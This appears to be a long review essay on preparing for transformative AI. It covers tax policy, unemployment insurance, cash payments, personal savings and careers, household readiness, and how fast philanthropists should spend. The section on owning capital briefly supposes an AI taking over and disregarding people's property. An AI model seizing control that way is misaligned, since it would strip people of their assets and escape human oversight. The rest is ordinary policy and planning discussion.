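Governments in rich countries get much of their revenue from taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that this tax base may shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest. They favour shifting taxes first to consumption and income from things in fixed supply, such as land, and later to AI capital.

The order matters because taxing capital early could slow the growth that is supposed to pay for protecting incomes. In the extreme scenario, raising 12 from capital income of 73 would require an extra tax of about 16%. If that discouraged investment, output and wages would rise less, as they do in the version of the model where capital expands slowly. A land tax avoids this risk because it can't reduce the amount of land.

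People who live on their investments also pay consumption taxes. Tabarrok calculates that with a labour share of 45%, each dollar moved from taxes on labour to taxes on consumption leaves workers 55 cents better off. Shifting taxes worth 5% of output would give them 2.75% of output, with no rise in total taxation. This assumes that workers do 45% of the spending. If capital owners reinvested most of their gains and workers did 60% of the spending, workers would gain 2% of output. People without jobs would lose, because they would pay more in shops without gaining from lower taxes on wages. Tabarrok accepts that they would still need payments.

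A token tax would instead apply to the use of AI, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. *Token Taxes*, by Irwin, Wu and Barez, proposes collecting it at the point of sale, which would let a country without its own AI companies tax its residents' use of AI that runs abroad. According to Zhao's Chinese-language account of a Harvard discussion (2026), Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, has compared a token tax to taxes on carbon or tobacco, as a way to curb excessive adoption.

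A tax on AI use would raise little at first. If Americans spent $300 billion a year on AI, a 20% tax would bring in at most $60 billion, or 0.2% of output. A fixed charge per token would also grow relative to the price of AI as models got cheaper. Ten cents per million tokens would have added 0.5% to the price of GPT-3.5 in 2022, but 250% to the price of a better model by early 2025. The tax is also poorly targeted at discouraging layoffs, because it falls equally on a hospital that uses AI to find tumours and a call centre that uses it to replace staff.

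### Choosing before anyone knows the scenario

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay from the DeepMind Institute, evaluates eleven policies against four criteria: whether a policy gives people agency and democratic power, protects their welfare, lasts across different scenarios, and is feasible for governments to introduce. These criteria often conflict. For example, unemployment insurance is easy to expand but gives nobody a stake in the new economy, while universal ownership would give everyone a stake but is hard to introduce.

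The time each policy needs is a reason to start some of them now. These are rough estimates for the United States:

| Policy | Time from decision to first effects | If AI spreads slowly | In the extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic unemployment insurance | Weeks to months | Useful in any recession | Essential, but covers only part of the loss |
| Wage insurance | About a year | Useful | Helps only those who find work |
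| Retraining | One to five years | Useful for some occupations | Too slow for most people |
| Cash payments | Weeks, if the government has people's bank details | Expensive for what it achieves | Probably necessary |
| Public or universal ownership | Decades from savings, sooner from shares | Ordinary investment returns | Very valuable |
| Shift from wage to consumption taxes | Two years or more | Depends on the design | Valuable |
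| Tax on AI use | A year or two | May slow useful adoption | Raises more as AI use grows |

Better unemployment insurance, limited wage insurance and an up-to-date payment system are worth having however quickly AI advances. They help people through ordinary recessions if AI spreads slowly, and the government will have no time to build anything else if it advances suddenly. In spring 2020 the American government sent money to tens of millions of bank accounts within three weeks of passing a law, because it already had their details from tax returns. Many people who didn't file returns waited much longer. The unemployment system was in worse shape, as many states' computers couldn't calculate a percentage of each worker's old wage. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week to benefits, so most recipients got more than they had earned at work.

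A large universal income, and the heavy taxes needed to fund it, would be worthwhile only if work became scarce. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly proposes expanded unemployment insurance for a serious disruption and basic income or shared ownership for unprecedented unemployment. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* questions whether AI companies can offer such a settlement in advance, because people usually win social contracts by demanding them from the powerful. But people will have less bargaining power if they wait until employers no longer need them. Congress could approve the larger payments now, to begin only if, for example, unemployment stayed above 10% for six months.

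Anthropic has also committed $200 million to a fund for research trials and evaluations of economic policies. A three-year trial of cash payments that starts in 2027 will produce its main results in 2030 or later. By then, in the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers would be out of a job. Trials of how quickly a state can find and pay 100,000 newly unemployed people could produce results within months.

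## What individuals and small organisations can do

Most advice on preparing for AI comes from people who expect it to transform the world soon, and even they think personal preparation matters only in some outcomes. Stored food, for example, won't help if AI kills everyone and won't be needed if life carries on as usual. In *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, Norman (2026) calls the cases in between the "messy middle". Examples include a pandemic far worse than Covid, cyberattacks on essential services and large riots.

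Preparing for the disruptive period before transformative AI makes most sense if takeoff lasts years. *Engaging Seriously with Short Timelines* plans for Christiano's slow takeoff because it is much easier to prepare for than a sudden leap, but acknowledges that a slow takeoff may not be the more likely of the two.

### Savings

Expecting transformative AI seems to weaken the case for saving. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (Levin, 2026) advises people to take the family trip to Italy now, because if AI goes well they will be so much richer in 2040 that the money would hardly matter, and if it goes badly they may be dead.

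In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Mowshowitz (2023) recommends saving nearly as much as one would have otherwise, because an ordinary future could still happen. During the Cold War, RAND's nuclear strategists didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them, but there was no nuclear war and they still had to retire.

Levin's argument works at the two extremes but not between them. Someone who stops saving at 35 will be in trouble at 65 if AI spreads slowly, and much sooner if they lose their job during a disruptive period. A commenter on Levin's post accepts part of this and endorses an emergency fund, but doubts that most readers have time to save enough to live on permanently.

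Some people who expect AGI soon avoid pensions because they don't want to lock their money away, but Americans can withdraw from retirement accounts early, sometimes with no loss compared to saving outside one. Suppose a worker pays 22% tax on the last $1,000 she earns. Outside a retirement account, she keeps $780. If she puts the whole $1,000 into an account, loses her job and withdraws it when her tax rate is 12%, she pays the 12% tax plus a 10% penalty and also keeps $780. If she withdraws it while her tax rate is still 22%, she keeps only $680. According to a comment on *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, means tests generally ignore retirement accounts, so money in them is less likely to disqualify someone from public support.

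### Owning capital

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* gives the main argument for owning assets. Most people get their income and much of their influence from their work. Once AI can do that work, anyone with money can get it done without hiring people. Owning some shares alongside a salary is partial insurance, since the owners of capital gain when workers lose.

Owning assets would give most people only a little insurance against lower wages. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the wages of cognitive workers end up 11.5% lower than without AI, and the yearly return on capital rises from 6.5% to 8.3%. Someone on $80,000 would lose $9,200 a year. If they owned $50,000 of assets, the higher return would give them an extra $900 a year. They would need about $510,000 of assets to make up for the lost pay. Rising share prices could help much more. If the $50,000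 tripled, the gain would cover nearly 11 years of lost pay, but nobody knows which shares would rise that much.

Shares are also only useful while markets and property rights hold. Governments could tax or seize the gains, and an AI that took over would have no reason to honour anyone's shares. *Keeping capital is the challenge* points out that investments also keep their value only if reliable information remains available. If investors can't tell a company's real accounts from forged ones, they can't know what they own. Holding shares as a hedge assumes a takeoff gradual enough for courts and stock exchanges to keep working, and if AI spreads slowly, holding them is just ordinary investing.

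Writers agree less about debt. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, suggests in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024) that long-term, fixed-rate loans could pay off in an AI boom. Mowshowitz advises against large debts other than a mortgage, because a loan due in 2033 must still be repaid if the world looks normal then. Debt is also poorly suited to people who fear losing their jobs, since they would have to keep making payments without a salary.

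### Work and skills

In *The skills AI will make more valuable* (2025), Todd argues that AI lowers the value of skills it has and raises the value of skills it lacks. Suppose an adviser spends half the week writing reports and half meeting clients. If AI writes the reports, the adviser can meet twice as many clients, so being good with clients becomes more valuable. This holds only if there are enough clients and AI can't handle the meetings too. Todd expects average wages to rise before they fall, so the advice applies only while automation is partial.

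The Future of Life Institute podcast *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI* summarises Todd's advice on skills as getting close to AI or far from it. The first option can be risky. In 2023 Mowshowitz leaned towards learning to code, reasoning that if AI wiped out the demand for coders, everyone would have bigger problems. Employers have since cut back on hiring young people for exposed jobs such as programming, with AI a plausible cause. The rest of the economy has stayed fairly normal, so weak demand for programmers may well be a new computer science graduate's biggest worry.

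Hands-on trades have relatively little exposure to AI, and in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario they pay about a third more than they would have without AI. But training takes years, and robots could eventually do this work too. Levin expects jobs that depend on human relationships to last longest, and recommends getting to know many people and earning their trust.

The expected arrival date of AGI matters most when someone is deciding whether to do long training. *Policy career planning* describes a normal career as earning about two "impact points" a year for more than 30 years, which makes it worth building credentials first. If someone gives up four points during two years of study and then earns three a year instead of two, they break even six years after starting. The study is an excellent investment if AGI arrives in 2045 but a bad one if it arrives in 2030.

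*Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (80,000 Hours, 2026) considers scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau in AI progress lasting decades. Todd thinks not everyone needs to plan for the shortest timeline. A senior official can already influence policy, but a new graduate has much less influence now and may do more good by preparing for AGI to arrive later.

### Outages and fraud

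Norman suggests spending about a week and a few hundred pounds on household readiness, then going back to preventing disasters. The list includes:

- food, water, medicine and batteries for one or two weeks
- a reusable respirator that fits, at roughly £20–£40, with spare filters
- a password manager, two-factor authentication and backups, at least one of them offline
- a rule that nobody in the family sends money in response to an urgent message without checking through another channel

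This advice has already spread beyond people who worry about superintelligence. *Practical Preparedness Checklist* (Torres, 2026), given out in an AI class for older adults at California State University, Fullerton, covers disruptions of three to seven days. Its first item is cash in small bills, because card payments may fail.

Stockpiles don't always help in disasters. *Do you want a first-principled preparedness guide* points out that food and blankets did little for the victims of Hurricane Katrina, who mostly died from drowning and injuries. It therefore makes sense to match supplies to the danger. Food and cash are useful for a week without power or card payments, but not enough for a disruption that lasts months. Of all the advice for individuals, this depends least on any view of AI takeoff, since storms and fraudsters exist anyway.

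### Health, relationships and judgement

Mowshowitz thinks that living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a day or perhaps a month, but not for years, and that people who try it lose touch with those around them and find it harder to admit a mistake. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* similarly argues that a slow life protects people from impulsive choices and makes them more likely to take long-term bets.

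Fast-moving news makes it harder to prepare. Levin recommends slow pleasures such as reading and gardening, and more time with elderly relatives, who may not live to benefit from better medicine. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan* recommends preparing for an uncertain prediction but calls it a terrible idea to change everything because of one. Writing a plan during a calm week takes very little effort, and people can check their impulses against it when they are frightened.

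Personal advice is riskiest when it leads to decisions people can't reverse. Levin tells people not to rush into having children, because fertility medicine should make pregnancy in one's 40s routine during the 2030s. Norman disagrees with this more than with anything else on the list, and Mowshowitz also thinks people should still have children. New treatments have to go through clinical trials that AI can't easily shorten. If the medicine comes ten years late, some people who waited will have lost the chance to have children.

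### Whether charities should spend now or later

Charities and donors face the same choice between spending and saving, with much larger sums. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Davidson discuss the case for holding most philanthropic money until an intelligence explosion is under way. They think investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold, and MacAskill expects money to buy more by then because AI will fully substitute for human workers.

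Carol N (2026) argues in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that a large donor should spend 30–50% of the current budget before the end of 2029, and reports that MacAskill would have them spend about 5%. Many future donors already own shares in AI companies, so their money will grow too, and other people's donations will matter less once it arrives. An essay from The Counterfactual puts the OpenAI Foundation's equity at $180 billion and notes that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth.

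To compare the options, suppose that what a donation achieves depends on its share of all spending on the problem that year. If total spending doubles, each dollar achieves half as much. The value of waiting, compared with spending now, is then:

asset growth × importance of the later period × chance the money is still usable / growth in total spending

"Importance" means how much more a given share of spending achieves later than now. The numbers below are invented and assume a three-year wait.

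| Assumptions | Asset growth | Importance | Chance still usable | Growth in total spending | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary returns | 1.2 times | 1 | 90% | 3 times | 0.36 |
| AI boom, flood of donations | 10 times | 1 | 80% | 50 times | 0.16 |
| Same, but the later period matters more | 10 times | 3 | 80% | 50 times | 0.48 |
| AI boom, donations arrive slowly | 10 times | 3 | 80% | 5 times | 4.8 |

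Even with a tenfold return, whether a donor should wait depends on what other donors do. In the second row, waiting is better only if a given share achieves more than about six times as much later. In the last row, waiting is clearly better because other donors are slow. If the others all follow MacAskill, money will be scarce now and abundant later, which favours spending now.

A commenter on Carol N's essay quotes Mowshowitz calling MacAskill's position "bonkers". Mowshowitz thinks that by the time the money is available, either people will have lost or funding will be plentiful and the best opportunities gone. Carol N attributes part of the disagreement to MacAskill's view that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value. Steering towards the best of them may then matter more than preventing extinction, and the chance to steer may come late.

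Older models mostly recommend more spending than MacAskill does. His 5% comes to about 1.5% of the starting sum a year, and Carol N's range comes to 9–15%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* suggests spending about 3% of capital a year near the median date for AGI. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) tentatively recommends at least 5%, and up to 35% in some cases.

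Holding money also makes sense only if the intelligence explosion lasts long enough for people to spend the money well. If it takes only a few months, a foundation might still be choosing its grants when the outcome is decided. Some projects also can't be hurried. A commenter on Carol N's essay gives the examples of growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. MacAskill agrees that spending now on ways to give faster and better later will often be best. Carol N thinks most ordinary giving already does this, because new organisations need years to learn their work and earn trust.

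*We need unhobbled donors* argues that small donors have an advantage because large donations will arrive slowly and unevenly. People who can give quickly could start neglected projects first.

### Using large amounts of AI labour

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the leading AI companies' safety plans all rely increasingly on AI. According to a summary of the interview, none of the companies has committed a particular share of its AI labour to safety during "crunch time", the period when AI is rapidly improving AI. Independent groups could do some of this safety work if they could afford it. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* proposes that funders encourage projects able to spend at least $100M on computing or AI services.

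Few small groups could make good use of a grant to run AI agents at scale today, because people still have to check the results. If five researchers can each check four results a day, they get through 100 in a working week. If AI agents produced 10,000 results in a week, checking them would take the researchers almost two years. None of the models Epoch AI tested in November met its standard on any task, so groups can't yet skip the checks. They can prepare by building automatic tests, collecting problems with known answers and practising how to divide work between people and AI. This preparation is useful in a slow takeoff, but it might help less in a sudden leap, because the company that built the best AI might never release it.

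A comment on *How do we prepare for final crunch time?* speculates that many groups of two to four people could get far more done together if they built enough trust and learned to work closely in advance. It also imagines people keeping their ordinary jobs until someone officially declares crunch time. But nobody is responsible for declaring it, so they would need to choose their own signal for when to leave those jobs.

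### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

The same problem affects organisations that don't work on AI. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* finds that these grantmakers are best prepared for a large increase in funding. Some are spending more this year so that the increase will be less abrupt. They have done less to prepare for the possibility that AI will change the problems they work on. A health charity, for example, might decide now that it will review every grant longer than five years if AI halves the time needed to develop a drug.

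A good trigger is something outsiders can observe, and the plan should also include conditions for reversing the change. 80,000 Hours moved its focus to AI and described this as "taking a bet" that might not pay off. An organisation that makes such a bet could set a date by which it expects to see certain effects of AI, and return to its earlier work if they haven't appeared.

Research groups can also plan for disasters. In *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Tegan Maharaj argues that they have a responsibility to use their specialised knowledge to limit suffering and learn from what happened, so that one disaster doesn't set off others. A group that has already agreed who will collect evidence and who will speak to officials could start this work within hours.

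### Whether private preparation only protects the well-off

Much of this advice is useless to people without money. A family living from payday to payday can't hedge by buying shares or move to a richer country. Even if everyone doubled their savings, the poorest would still be the poorest. One commenter on Levin's post thought the list amounted to passively accepting disenfranchisement, and that the real issue was who holds power over AI. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* shares some of this worry. It discourages readers from responding by taking jobs in finance, and encourages them to do something ambitious while people can still shape the future.

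Extra savings may not make even financially comfortable people much more secure. In another comment under Levin's post, the writer thinks it highly unlikely that having $300,000 rather than $100,000 invested at takeoff would measurably change the share of resources a person could later control.

Private preparation can help other people. *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* observes that friends often dismiss warnings about AI because the person giving them doesn't act worried. Visible preparation might make the warning more believable, though a bunker could just as easily make it seem eccentric. The argument is stronger for cheap supplies, because a household that bought masks and food in a quiet year won't compete for them in an emergency, which leaves more for people who couldn't buy early.

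That reply doesn't apply to land, citizenship or a large portfolio, which mostly improve the owner's position relative to everyone else's. Protecting people who lack these things requires public measures, such as unemployment insurance that expands automatically and a way to pay people quickly.
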